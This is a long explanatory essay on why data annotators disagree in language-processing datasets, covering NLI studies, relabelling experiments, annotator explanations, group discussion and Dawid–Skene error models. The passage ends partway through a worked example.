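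Annotators confused the same categories in all three types of text. They disagreed over whether "stone" in "stone lion" is an adjective or a noun, and whether "my" in "my house" is a pronoun or a determiner (the category of "the" and "this"). The rank correlation between the confusions in two types of text, which would be 1 if their order of frequency were the same, ranged from 0.64 for conversations and newspapers to 0.87 for conversations and Twitter. 177 crowdworkers without the linguists' training confused much the same categories as the linguists. Even the confusions in a French corpus correlated weakly (0.29) with those in the English Twitter posts.

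These correlations rule out purely random slips but not repeated mistakes, since people may make the same mistake in every kind of text. Plank and colleagues therefore also examined individual conflicts, using a program to find words in the newspaper text that had different tags in identical surroundings. This gave them 440 pairs of conflicting tags. Three linguists with doctorates judged whether each tag was plausible in context. About 20% of the conflicting annotations were errors and the rest were debatable. Errors made up less than 2% of all annotations, including the undisputed ones. The researchers also showed ten of the examples to nine linguistics faculty members, who disagreed among themselves about eight.

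Plank and colleagues conclude that true errors are rare enough to ignore and that most conflicts come from hard cases. The second claim is better supported than the first. Their search finds only conflicts, so a mistake that annotators make every time never reaches the three judges. "Plausible" is also a weak standard, and they say explicitly that they do not consider the competing tags equally good. The figure applies to annotators working without rules for hard cases. Under guidelines as detailed as Santorini's for the Penn Treebank, some of the debatable tags would be wrong.

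### Fifty labels, then a hundred

To study disagreement in natural language inference, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, took 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets and showed each pair to 50 crowdworkers. The workers used a slider, running from definitely false to definitely true, to rate how likely the hypothesis was, given the premise. After the researchers removed unreliable workers and unusable answers, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 answers each.

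If disagreement were only noise around one right answer, the answers to a pair should form a single bell curve, which might be wide for a difficult pair and narrow for an easy one. Two humps would mean that the workers fell into two camps. For each pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside ten answers and fitted two curves to the rest, one with a single hump and one that could have more if the data supported them. They then checked how well each curve predicted the ten answers. One hump was enough for most pairs. For 20% of the pairs, a second hump held more than a fifth of the weight, and where the two curves differed, the one with extra humps usually predicted the ten answers better. In one such pair, the workers were divided over whether swatting something necessarily means hitting it with force.

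To check whether the two camps had just imagined different contexts, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski ran a further experiment in which some workers saw only two words, others two sentences, and others a whole paragraph before the hypothesis. More context led to more disagreement, with the variance of the answers rising from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. For example, most people agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking, but workers who read a passage about boating on a particular canal were divided. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski treat this finding as exploratory because reading a paragraph is also harder work.

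Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 labels per item for *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, includes 3,113 pairs from the Stanford corpus and its more varied successor, MNLI, chosen because only three of the five original votes had supported the gold label. With 100 votes, the majority label changed for 25% of the Stanford pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. These rates don't apply to ordinary items, because the researchers had picked the least certain ones. The changed labels make up about 4% and 5% of the full development sets from which the pairs came.

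Collecting 100 new votes per pair confirmed some of the disagreements and resolved others. In one pair, the premise describes a person gliding with a huge parachute, and the hypothesis is that the person is "falling to safety". The original vote was three for entailment and two for neutral, and the new vote split 50 to 50. In another pair, a woman on a bench is wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The original vote was also three to two for entailment, but 93 of the 100 new workers chose neutral. With only five votes, a team can't reliably tell a lasting disagreement from one that more votes would resolve.

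Even when 100 workers label the same pair, their votes need interpreting. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) sorts the likely causes of disagreement in 450 ChaosNLI pairs and 60 others into ten categories. In one pair, a speaker calls something absurd and "Sir James nodded again", and workers had to judge whether it follows that Sir James thinks it's absurd. Of the 100 workers, 63 chose entailment and 35 chose neutral. They may all have thought it likely but not certain, and differed only in how much certainty entailment requires.

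In other pairs, readers may each be sure of their answer but interpret the sentences differently. One premise states that magnet schools "unfortunately" began to undo desegregation in Charlotte, and the hypothesis is that this was happening "thanks to" the schools. A reader who attends to the events will see entailment, while one who attends to the speaker's attitude may see contradiction. The vote was 81 for entailment and 13 for contradiction. Vote counts don't show whether people shared a doubt or understood the sentences differently.

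### Reasons and habits

Plank (2022) called this kind of disagreement "human label variation", the name it now has, in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*. She argues that researchers have wrongly treated it as noise to minimise, when some of it is genuine variation that comes from disagreement, subjectivity or several plausible answers. Votes alone can't establish that variation is genuine, so other researchers began to ask annotators for their reasons.

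Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023), in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, collected at least ten explanations for each of 122 MNLI pairs. They found that people interpreted the sentences in systematically different ways, and that some chose the same label for different reasons. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, sorted these explanations, and those from Weber-Genzel and colleagues' data, into eight kinds of reasoning, such as noting that the premise does not mention something or drawing on knowledge of the world.

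Hong and colleagues compared the explanations of four annotators in both datasets. When all four chose the same label, a pair of explanations used the same kind of reasoning 76% of the time in Weber-Genzel and colleagues' data and 62% of the time in the other dataset. When the four used all three labels between them, the figures were 50% and 54%. Agreement on a label is therefore a poor guide to agreement in reasoning, especially in the other dataset.

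The study also supports one feature of the 2009 model, the idea that annotators have their own leanings. Among the four people who labelled Weber-Genzel and colleagues' items, one chose neutral 44% of the time and another nearly 60% of the time, though they read the same sentences. In the other dataset, one annotator inferred the answer from background knowledge in 54% of explanations and another in 16%. Some of the variation in labels therefore comes from the annotators' habits rather than from anything particular to the item.

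One pair shows how explanations can reveal a mistake. The premise is that an author started a study with some hunches about what can go wrong in the management of an agency, and the hypothesis is that these hunches weren't realistic. One annotator chose neutral because the text doesn't indicate how realistic they were. Another chose contradiction and wrote, "It was not stated that the hunches were unrealistic." Both made the same observation, but it supports only neutral. Hong and colleagues present the pair as an example of people reasoning alike but labelling differently. It looks more like one correct label and one error, although other annotators had better reasons for choosing contradiction, such as that an author who studies a topic probably knows something about it.

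### Does persistent disagreement make labels valid?

The case for treating competing labels as valid often rests on an argument that few papers spell out:

1. The disagreement persists when more people label the item.
2. It is systematic, so it isn't the result of random slips.
3. The annotators are competent.
4. Therefore, the competing labels are valid.

The first premise holds for some items, such as the parachute, but not for others, such as the headphones. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found a substantial second camp for only a fifth of their pairs. The recurring confusions in part-of-speech tags and the curves that predicted new answers both support the second premise well.

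Competence is harder to establish. Nie and colleagues were strict by the standards of crowdsourcing. They used an entrance test for NLI, which about 40% of people failed, and later blocked others for poor work. Those who stayed were around 92% accurate on the control questions, but these were all items on which more than 95% of earlier workers had agreed. Passing them shows that a worker is attentive and understands the task, but not that they can handle a subtle case. Plank and colleagues' trained linguists are better evidence on this point.

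Disagreement can be persistent, systematic and found among competent annotators, and still result from error. Suppose that many people use the same faulty shortcut and the rest do not. The disagreement will persist, because new annotators will include users of the shortcut in about the same proportion. It will also be systematic, because the shortcut fails on the same kinds of item. And the people who use it may be competent on ordinary items. Collecting more labels only gives a more precise estimate of how many people make the mistake.

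Jiang and de Marneffe describe two patterns that may be shortcuts of this kind. When a hypothesis repeats most of the premise's words, people tend to choose entailment. In one pair, the premise is that something "sounds convincing" when a town's white residents say it, and the hypothesis is that those residents "think it sounds convincing". The premise doesn't specify who is convinced, yet 68 of 100 workers chose entailment. People also tend to overlook small additions. One premise gives the share of a hospital company's beds that are empty, and the hypothesis repeats the figure and adds "said the report". The premise doesn't mention a report, so on a strict reading it doesn't entail the hypothesis, but 97 of the 100 workers chose entailment.

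These patterns are not the usual cause of disagreement. Jiang and de Marneffe found small additions in 51 of the 450 ChaosNLI pairs and heavy repetition in 8, whereas 165 involved an inference that was likely but not certain. So the argument may well be right about most items, but it gives no way to identify the exceptions.

*How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (Choi, 2026) tests another possible shortcut, which is to check whether the hypothesis describes the same situation in more general words. This gives the right answer for "Some dogs bark", which entails "Some animals bark", but the wrong one for "No dogs bark", which does not entail "No animals bark". Words such as "not", "few", "most" and "only" can also make the check fail. If some annotators rely on this check and others reason more carefully, hypotheses that contain such words should attract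 more disagreement.

The presence of such words is only slightly related to how evenly annotators' votes are spread. Choi used a program to sort the hypotheses of all 3,113 ChaosNLI pairs by whether they contained them. This explained 3.3% to 3.6% of the variation in the spread of votes, compared with 5% for a model with 20 grammatical features. Errors by the program could account for most of the difference between the groups. Choi also found no detectable difference in the kinds of explanation that annotators gave. So this shortcut is probably not a major source of disagreement in ChaosNLI. But we can learn little from this result about mistakes that nearly everyone makes, because these produce agreement, and ChaosNLI contains only pairs on which the original annotators had disagreed.

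### The perspectivist reply

Perspectivists hold that a dataset should record the range of judgements in a population instead of a single truth. They can ask by what standard the 97 workers were wrong about the report. Under an early and influential definition of the task, which Pavlick and Kwiatkowski quote, a premise entails a hypothesis if a typical human reader would infer that the hypothesis is "most likely true". By that definition, the 97 workers were right and the strict reading applies the wrong standard.

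The workers also didn't ignore every addition. When a premise stated that people could hire windsurfing equipment in Tel Aviv and the hypothesis added "all year round", only 7 of 100 accepted it. Jiang and de Marneffe suggest that people overlook an addition when it is not the main point of the sentence. People normally read this way, so a system meant to predict ordinary readers' inferences should accept such additions too. A program that checks summaries for accuracy should reject them, because a summary that invents a report is inaccurate even if few people notice.

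This reply is partly convincing, but it makes validity depend on the purpose of the labels, and it doesn't justify every minority label. A worker who misread "can" as "cannot" hasn't offered a perspective on the sentence. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, accept that much variation is meaningful but criticise earlier work for treating all of it that way, when errors and valid differences can occur in the same set of labels. Weber-Genzel and colleagues found errors among the varying labels in their data. Gruber and colleagues also point out circular reasoning in which researchers take disagreement as evidence that a task is subjective, then use that subjectivity to justify treating the disagreement as legitimate.

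Röttger and colleagues propose avoiding this circularity by deciding what the labels are for before collecting them. In a descriptive task, annotators give their own views, and the dataset works like a survey. In a prescriptive task, they apply the guidelines' single standard, whether or not they agree with it. A researcher studying attitudes to hate speech needs descriptive labels, while a company training a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive ones.

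Disagreement between annotators means different things in prescriptive and descriptive tasks. In a prescriptive task, it shows that somebody misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines need work. Persistent disagreement doesn't justify a label there, and if half the annotators keep breaking a rule, the team should probably rewrite the rule. In a descriptive task, people can legitimately disagree forever, so persistent disagreement is almost enough to show that the competing labels are legitimate, provided that each label reflects what the annotator really thinks.

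Annotators who are not Black are more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Röttger and colleagues mention this finding in discussing both surveys of attitudes and labelling under a set policy. Researchers surveying attitudes can treat it as a result, but it depends on who took part, so they have to decide whose views they want to represent. For a company whose policy doesn't prohibit the dialect, it is a bias that produces wrong labels.

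NLI datasets often fall between recording annotators' own beliefs and applying one standard. Nie and colleagues wanted to record the distribution of opinions, but their instructions warned workers that a program would estimate their accuracy and might disqualify them. This gave workers a reason to choose the expected answer over their sincere one. Röttger and colleagues warn that datasets that don't choose between the two aims neither capture people's beliefs in an interpretable way nor apply one standard consistently.

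A team that chooses the descriptive approach still has to look for errors, and in one respect they are harder to find. Röttger and colleagues note that without a specified right answer, a team can't tell from the labels alone whether an annotator holds an unusual view or has made a mistake.

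## Asking annotators again: repeated judgements, reasons and discussion

When the labels alone don't show whether an annotator made a mistake, a team can ask annotators to label the same item again weeks later, explain their labels, or discuss the item with those who disagree. All three methods expose mistakes that a single round of labelling doesn't reveal, but each also misses some mistakes and wrongly flags some labels as mistakes.

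### Labelling the same item twice

An annotator who clicks the wrong button will probably not do it again on the same item, whereas one with a settled opinion should choose the same label each time. Suppose an annotator choosing between two labels slips at random on 5% of items. If they label 1,000 items twice, about 95 items will get two different labels, and only two or three will get the same wrong label both times. Almost every slip therefore shows up as a change of label. Researchers call an annotator's consistency with their own earlier labels intra-annotator agreement.

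Few studies measure whether annotators give the same label when asked again. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported this, over half of them about machine translation. Of the papers that said how long annotators waited before relabelling, most had them do it in the same session, when they could remember their answers. Li et al. (2010), one of two studies in the review that varied the interval, found that people matching the words of a text to its translation became steadily less consistent as the gap grew from a week to a month.

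Abercrombie and colleagues then ran their own experiment, in which 16 crowdworkers each labelled the same 200 items twice, two weeks apart. The items came from four existing datasets, 50 from each, and the original annotators had disagreed on all of them. Two of the tasks, spotting offensive language and judging sentiment, are usually considered matters of opinion. The other two were natural language inference and anaphora, which here meant deciding whether an expression refers to anything, as "it" does in "it bit me" but not in "it is raining".

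| Task | Same label as another worker | Same label as two weeks earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Inference | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Anaphora | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| All tasks | 66.7% | 74.2% |

On average, the workers changed their labels on about a quarter of the items. No worker was much more consistent than the rest, with the most consistent repeating 81.5% of their labels and the least consistent 67.5%. If random slips explained all the changes in the offensive-language task, the workers must have slipped on about 15% of their labels, which seems too many for a choice between two buttons. More likely, they had no settled view of many of these items, which were in the sample because people had disagreed about them before.

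The two columns are also surprisingly close. Two different workers disagreed 33% of the time, and workers disagreed with their own earlier labels 26% of the time. So most of the disagreement in this sample is the kind that also appears when one person labels the same item twice, and lasting differences between people may account for only the rest. The gap is widest for inference, where one might expect personal views to matter least.

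An experiment on hate speech produced almost the same average. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, had 22 speakers of German and English label 96 texts as hateful or not hateful, and then relabel them two to eight weeks later. The annotators gave the same label both times in 74.5% of cases. The majority label stayed the same for 88.4% of texts, because individual changes partly cancelled out.

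This time the annotators' scores ranged from 20% to 91.6%. Labelling by coin toss would have given about 50%, so carelessness cannot explain the lowest score. That annotator may have switched from a very narrow idea of hate speech to a very broad one, or the other way round. All 22 annotators had correctly labelled the clear-cut hateful examples that the researchers mixed in, but someone with either idea could have done that.

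### Combining the two kinds of agreement

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use both kinds of agreement to find out why people disagree about an item. As in Harvey and colleagues' suggestion to ask the same people again, settled opinions should last and guesses should not. The percentages show how many of the 200 items fell into each group:

| | Low agreement between annotators | High agreement between annotators |
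|---|---|---|
| **Annotators repeat their labels** | Differing opinions (14.5%) | Straightforward (40%) |
| **Annotators change their labels** | Ambiguous, difficult or badly labelled (36.5%) | Systematic errors or changed values (9%) |

To check this scheme, two postdoctoral researchers read the items and judged whether each was subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their verdicts were not detectably related to the agreement figures, and Abercrombie and colleagues say the experiment failed to validate their theory. But the test was weak. The two experts agreed so little with each other (kappa was 0.47 on inference, 0.11 on sentiment and 0.02 on anaphora) that even a sound scheme would probably have failed to match their verdicts. With only 16 workers, the self-agreement figure for a typical item also has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, which is enough to put many items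 in the wrong group.

### Stable mistakes and reasonable changes

Asking annotators to repeat their judgements could not reveal a lasting misunderstanding, even with thousands of workers. An annotator who thinks "neutral" describes the tone of a sentence will misapply the label very consistently.

*Correction as Annotation* (2026) describes a grammatically annotated collection of medieval Latin documents. Its author, the only annotator, met the same stock phrases again weeks or months later, with no record of the earlier decisions. The two analyses gave words the same part of speech 99.3% of the time and always agreed on which word each word depends on. The paper notes that a second annotator might still have applied the scheme differently, and that stock phrases are the easiest to annotate consistently.

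Annotators can also be consistent with themselves and still disagree a lot with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI responses were on five-point scales. When they saw a pair again, no rating moved by more than one point, yet agreement between raters about similarity of meaning was low (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33). One point is a generous margin on such a short scale, but each rater seems to have had their own idea of what "similar" means. Repeating the question cannot show whether all those ideas were legitimate or some raters had misunderstood the scale.

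Some teams combine both kinds of agreement into a single score for each annotator. The software in *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) uses a weighted combination of an annotator's agreement with themselves and their average agreement with others. This rightly lowers the scores of erratic annotators, but it also penalises consistent annotators who hold a minority view and gives top scores to annotators who all share the same misunderstanding.

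Annotators may change a label because they have got better at the task, in which case the second label is the one to trust. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) studies this by comparing the labels people gave the same texts before and after the main annotation work.

Changes can also follow a pattern that slips would not. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, studied an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments, gave each segment one of seven labels for its role in the chain of causes, and repeated the work months later. The second time, the expert cut the texts in much the same places and used the labels in much the same order, but shifted the labels by one step. The expert seems to have changed their mind about where each phase of the story begins.

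### Asking for reasons

A second label shows whether an annotator changed their mind, but not why. Weber-Genzel and colleagues therefore asked annotators for their reasons and based their definition of error on the answers. Their four annotators were master's students in computational linguistics and one of the researchers.

In the first round, each annotator read the same 500 sentence pairs, drawn at random from the MNLI part of ChaosNLI. They chose one or more labels for each pair and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label they chose. They could also answer "I don't know". The researchers set aside those 331 answers, which left 1,933 labels with explanations.

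The second round began at least a month later. Each annotator saw all the explanations for a pair, including their own, without names, and answered "yes", "no" or "I don't know" to whether each one made sense for its label. The four annotators each judged 1,933 explanations, making 7,732 judgements in total. The two rounds took each annotator about 41 hours, or about 20 minutes per sentence pair for all four combined.

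The researchers count a label as an error if none of the annotators who chose it answered "yes" about their own explanation. They also tried a second test, in which an explanation passes if at least two of the other three annotators accept it.

One pair contains what looks like a pure slip, which can be detected with the rule. The premise says that some people made little effort to convert the local inhabitants to Christianity "despite the Jesuit presence in Asia", and the hypothesis says that the Jesuits helped to convert them. All four annotators chose contradiction. One of them also chose entailment, explaining that both sentences suggest "that the speaker does not understand". Neither sentence mentions a speaker, so the explanation probably belonged to a different pair. All four annotators rejected the explanation, including the one who wrote it.

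| | At first | After authors judged their own explanations | After the others judged them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 1,933 | 1,712 | 1,601 |
| Different labels, summed over all pairs | 878 | 749 | 642 |
| Labels per pair | 1.76 | 1.50 | 1.28 |
| Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

After the annotators withdrew the labels they no longer believed in, the average pair still had 1.50 labels, so errors and valid variation occur in the same data.

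The rise in agreement is less informative. Deleting labels that the other annotators reject almost always makes the remaining labels agree better, so the 0.69 is partly a result of the method. The 0.50 is better evidence, because annotators could keep their own labels even when few others agreed. But they had just read everyone else's reasons, which may have made their judgements more alike.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues report that annotators identified their own errors in 188 of the 500 pairs, or 37.6%. This figure can't refer to errors as the rule defines them, because only 129 labels failed the rule (878 minus 749), so at most 129 pairs, or 26%, can contain one. The higher figure probably counts every pair with a withdrawn explanation, even if another annotator's explanation kept the label from failing the rule.

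Annotators did not uphold 16% of their explanations for entailment and 18% of those for contradiction, but only 6% of those for neutral. They may find it easier to keep believing that a text leaves a claim open than that it settles whether the claim is true.

### When authors and colleagues disagree

How the pair about newspaper preprints is classified depends heavily on whose judgement counts. The premise gives a possible cost as low as 5 or 6 cents, while the hypothesis gives a possible cost of "as much as $5".

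| Label | Written by | Explanation, in short | Author's later verdict | Others who accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Annotator 4 | $5 for a piece of newspaper | No | 0 of 3 |
| Neutral | Annotator 1 | The text gives only the lowest price | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Neutral | Annotator 3 | The text doesn't give the highest price | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Contradiction | Annotator 2 | It says 5 or 6 cents, not $5 | No | 2 of 3 |

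Under the rule, only neutral is valid, and entailment and contradiction are errors. Under the second test, contradiction is also valid, because annotators 3 and 4 accepted the explanation for it, even though the annotator who wrote that explanation no longer did.

Annotator 3 had written that the text doesn't give the highest price, which means that it can't rule out $5. Oddly, the same annotator accepted an explanation in which the text does rule out $5. Perhaps annotators 3 and 4 were answering the question as the researchers had worded it. "5 or 6 cents, not $5" does make sense as a reason for choosing contradiction, because a reader can see what its author was thinking. Whether the reason is correct is a stricter question, and annotators may be more inclined to ask it about their own labels. If so, the researchers were right to rely on annotators' judgements of their own labels here,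 and approval from other annotators is weaker evidence of validity than it looks.

### How far to trust the error rule

In the second round, annotators reread their labels beside everyone else's reasons, which can correct a misunderstanding that asking the same question again would miss. In one pair, the premise says that students of human misery can "savor" its sadness, and the hypothesis says that they will be delighted. Annotator 4 chose contradiction and explained, "Savor means to understand. Not to enjoy." Somebody who believes that would presumably choose contradiction every time. In the second round, annotator 4 read a colleague's comment that "savor" implies delight, and withdrew the label.

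But annotators can also abandon a sensible answer after reading other people's reasons. Annotator 1 had chosen neutral for the same pair because it wasn't clear that the students would be delighted, but later rejected that explanation and accepted the one for entailment. Annotators 3 and 4 still found neutral reasonable, and the label was kept only because annotator 3 had given much the same explanation and stood by it. Nobody can tell from the data whether annotator 1 saw a mistake or gave way to a confident colleague. Asking half of the annotators to review their own explanations before seeing anyone else's would have helped to distinguish these two possibilities.

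Some evidence from language models suggests that the score an explanation gets depends on whether it is seen alone or with others. In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) repeated the procedure with language models, which wrote explanations for the same 500 pairs and then scored them from 0 to 1. The largest Llama model tested gave an average score of 0.85 when it saw one explanation at a time and 0.65 when it saw all of its explanations for a pair together. People may not behave the same way, but an annotator might also be satisfied with a reason until they see a better one.

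The rule also counts doubt as rejection. One annotator who chose contradiction for the Jesuit pair later answered "I don't know" about their own explanation, although the other three annotators accepted it. The explanation was incomplete, mentioning only that the people did not try to expand their territory, but the label was right. The label stood because others had also chosen it. If only this annotator had chosen it, the rule would have counted it as an error. Such cases are probably uncommon. Annotators answered "I don't know" in 158 of the 7,732 judgements, and if these were spread evenly, about 40 of the 221 explanations that their own writers failed to uphold were cases of doubt.

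A label is much more likely to be counted as an error if it has only one explanation. Annotators failed to uphold 11% of their own explanations. If these failures were independent, a label with one explanation would have an 11% chance of being counted as an error, and a label with two would have about a 1% chance. Although the rule doesn't mention majorities, in practice the labels it marks as errors are mostly ones that only one person chose.

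The rule can also leave a popular mistake in place. In one premise, "he" steps across a threshold and "Tommy brought the picture down with terrific force on his head". The hypothesis is that Tommy hurt his head bringing the picture down. The more natural reading of the premise is that Tommy hits somebody who is coming through a door. Three annotators nevertheless chose entailment, one of them because "the picture hit Tommy in the head", and all three stood by their explanations in the second round. Annotator 3 did so while accepting that it was unclear who had been hurt. The grammar allows their reading, so perhaps entailment should be kept as one of several labels. But the rule would have kept it even if the reading had been impossible, because the annotators stood by their explanations.

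Zuo and colleagues tested how the rule affected training. They trained two small language models on the labels from the first round, then trained them again without the labels the annotators had rejected. Both times, they compared the models' predictions for 550 other sentence pairs with the votes of 100 people. If the rejected labels were errors, removing them should have brought the predictions closer to the votes. Instead, the average distance between them (the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match) rose from about 0.17 to 0.25 for both models.

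This result counts against the rule, but there are other possible explanations. The training data gave equal weight to every label on a pair, so removing one of two labels made the annotators appear unanimous. That makes the model's predictions more extreme, and this measure penalises extreme predictions heavily. The distance also rose in 23 of 24 comparisons in which language models had chosen the labels to remove. If many of the 100 voters made the same mistakes as the four annotators, a model would also match the votes less well after training on corrected data. It is harder to explain away the separate score for predicting the right labels, which improved when language models chose the labels to remove and fell when the annotators chose them.

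The error rates shouldn't be applied to other data, because the pairs came from a collection of unusually divisive items and only four people judged them. Chew and colleagues found that how often people reject their own labels depends heavily on the person and hardly at all on the item, so four other annotators might have produced a very different number of errors.

### Letting annotators argue

Annotators can discuss each other's reasons as well as read them. They can ask questions, point to a rule or show a colleague an overlooked detail. Disagreement that disappears after discussion may have come from a mistake, but each side may have a legitimate view if it persists.

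In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (2018), Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues studied which disagreements between annotators can be resolved. They recruited 316 crowdworkers for two tasks. One was to decide whether Amazon reviews were sarcastic, without being given a definition of sarcasm. The other was to decide, using written rules, whether a sentence expressed a particular relation between a person and a place, such as that Nicolas Sarkozy lived in France.

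Each worker first labelled ten texts alone. Software then put them into groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. They exchanged written arguments under pseudonyms in two rounds an hour apart. Finally, each worker privately chose one of the two labels or "irresolvable". The researchers counted a case as resolved only if everyone in the group chose the same one of the two labels. Some workers dropped out, which left 206 groups of three and 102 pairs.

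Groups were less likely to reach agreement if their members put the disagreement down to personal taste, a vague definition or contradictory evidence in the text. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of agreement were almost 90% lower in a group where everyone blamed personal taste than in one where nobody did. The odds were about 77% lower for each of the other two reasons. The odds of agreement for groups of three were about half those for pairs.

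These results fit the idea that genuine differences of opinion survive discussion, but the workers named the causes after they had talked, and may have called a question a matter of taste because they had failed to agree. In the model, which allowed for the other factors, the two tasks didn't differ significantly, and the estimate slightly favoured sarcasm. If matters of opinion resist discussion, the task without a definition should have left more groups divided.

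### Correction or social pressure?

When a group comes to agree, its members may have found a mistake, or they may have wanted to finish. Schaekermann and colleagues had correct answers for 25 of the sentences about people and places, and on these, discussion made the labels more accurate. They also had 24 workers reconsider their answers alone, and another 26 reconsider after seeing how others had answered but without talking to them. Neither group improved detectably, so the improvement probably came from the arguments rather than from taking a second look or learning that others disagreed. However, the accuracy scores leave out answers that workers changed to "irresolvable", which may have removed some of the hardest cases.

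Workers' accounts suggest how discussion exposed mistakes. One wrote, "After rereading, I realize the whole review is a joke". Another said the definition of living somewhere had made the answer clear, and others noticed that they had been assuming things that weren't in the sentence.

In another experiment, *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) paired workers who had given different answers on tasks with right answers, and let them argue in a live chat. Accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8% in a word-association game. On sentences about people and places it rose by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points in an earlier system that showed workers a single written counterargument. In pilot tests, workers persuaded their partners more easily when they cited the task's instructions, so the researchers gave each rule a short, easily quoted name. An annotator who changes a label after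 a colleague points to a rule has very probably corrected an error.

No such check exists for sarcasm, and the evidence against social pressure there is weaker than it sounds. Schaekermann and colleagues looked at groups that had started with two people against one. These groups ended on the majority's label about as often as they didn't, and the researchers conclude that their procedure discouraged groupthink, the habit of going along with the group. But the other outcomes include every group that never agreed, so the test could have given the same result even if hardly any majorities had come round to the minority. Comparing wins for the majority with wins for the minority would have been more informative.

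The payment scheme may also have encouraged people to give in. Workers earned $1 for each stage, plus a 50-cent bonus for every disagreement in which the whole group voted for the correct expert answer, so nobody could earn the bonus if one member held out. However, "irresolvable" could also be the correct answer, and workers voted without seeing each other's final choices.

Giving the same item to several groups would be a better way to tell whether discussion corrects mistakes or pressures the minority into agreeing. Schaekermann and colleagues did this with the ten most divisive items in each task, using up to 16 groups per item. If nearly all groups settle on "sarcastic", including those that began with two people against it, the review probably contains evidence of sarcasm that those people had missed. If each group settles on whichever label had two votes at the start, the discussions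 mostly show that two people can get a third to give in.

Discussion can be useful even when nobody changes their mind, because it shows what each person was trying to judge. In *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), annotators looked for sentences hostile to autistic people. Their discussions showed that some considered how a sentence might affect an autistic reader, while others tried to work out who had written it and in what tone. More labels would not have settled their disagreements, since they were answering different questions.

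*Judgment Sieve* (2023) describes a procedure that uses discussion only where it is likely to help. Annotators mark the range of ratings they would accept for an item instead of choosing one. Suppose two people, asked for a single toxicity rating from 0 to 10, would give a comment a 3 and a 7. If both would accept anything from 2 to 8, both are unsure and more information about the comment could resolve their doubt, so the procedure adds context. If one would accept only 2 to 3 and the other only 7 to 8, each is sure and they disagree, so a new group labels the item, discusses it and writes a guideline for later annotators to apply to similar items. The group doesn't have to agree on how toxic the comment is.

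## Statistical models that divide disagreement into sources

Suppose nine of ten annotators label a post "not offensive" and one labels it "offensive". That annotator may have made a mistake, or may have understood the post and found it offensive. By the time anyone analyses a dataset, its annotators are usually no longer available to ask, so statisticians have built models to try to infer the sources of disagreement from the labels.

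### Nine against one

The counts alone can't show whether an "offensive" label is a slip or a real opinion. If nobody finds the post offensive but each annotator slips 10% of the time, the chance that exactly one of ten labels is "offensive" is 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or 39%. The chance is the same if nobody slips but 10% of people find the post offensive, or if 5% find it offensive and the slip rate is about 5.6%. In statistical terms, the data do not identify the two rates, because different values predict exactly the same counts. Labels from a thousand annotators would give a more precise estimate of the share of "offensive" labels, but still wouldn't separate slips from opinions.

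Small teams have a similar problem even if every item has one true label. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) proves that one annotator's labels do not determine how often that annotator is wrong, and that labels from two annotators are generally not enough either. For example, an annotator who marks 30% of posts as offensive may have made no mistakes, or only 20% of the posts may be offensive and the annotator marked all of those plus an eighth of the harmless ones.

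A third annotator helps because two don't provide enough information to estimate their error rates. Two annotators choosing between two labels can produce four combinations, whose frequencies give three independent numbers. But there are five unknowns: the share of offensive posts, and each annotator's error rates on offensive and on harmless posts. Three annotators give seven independent numbers for seven unknowns, which is usually enough to estimate them if the annotators do better than chance and make their mistakes independently.

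So a model needs an assumption or further data, in addition to the counts, to separate slips from valid minority readings.

### A hidden true label

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) addresses errors in patient records. Its model assumes that every item has one true label, which nobody observes. The model also requires a record of who gave which label, so that it can compare annotators across many items. Each annotator has a confusion matrix, a table that gives the probability of each response for each true label. One annotator might recognise 95% of offensive posts but also mark 20% of harmless posts as offensive. The key assumption, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), is that the annotators' responses are independent of each other once the true label is fixed.

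Anyone who knew the true labels could work out the confusion matrices by counting, and anyone who knew the matrices could work out the probable true labels. Dawid and Skene know neither, so they start with a guess and alternate between the two calculations until the results stop changing. Here is one round on an invented set of 100 posts with three annotators:

| A | B | C | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|
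| Offensive | Offensive | Offensive | 20 |
| Not | Not | Not | 48 |
| Offensive | Not | Not | 15 |
| Not | Offensive | Not | 15 |
| Offensive | Offensive | Not | 2 |

A convenient first guess is the majority vote, which classes 22 posts as offensive and 78 as harmless. By that guess, A and B each flagged all 22 offensive posts, but also 15 of the 78 harmless ones (19.2%). C flagged 20 of the 22 offensive posts and none of the harmless ones.

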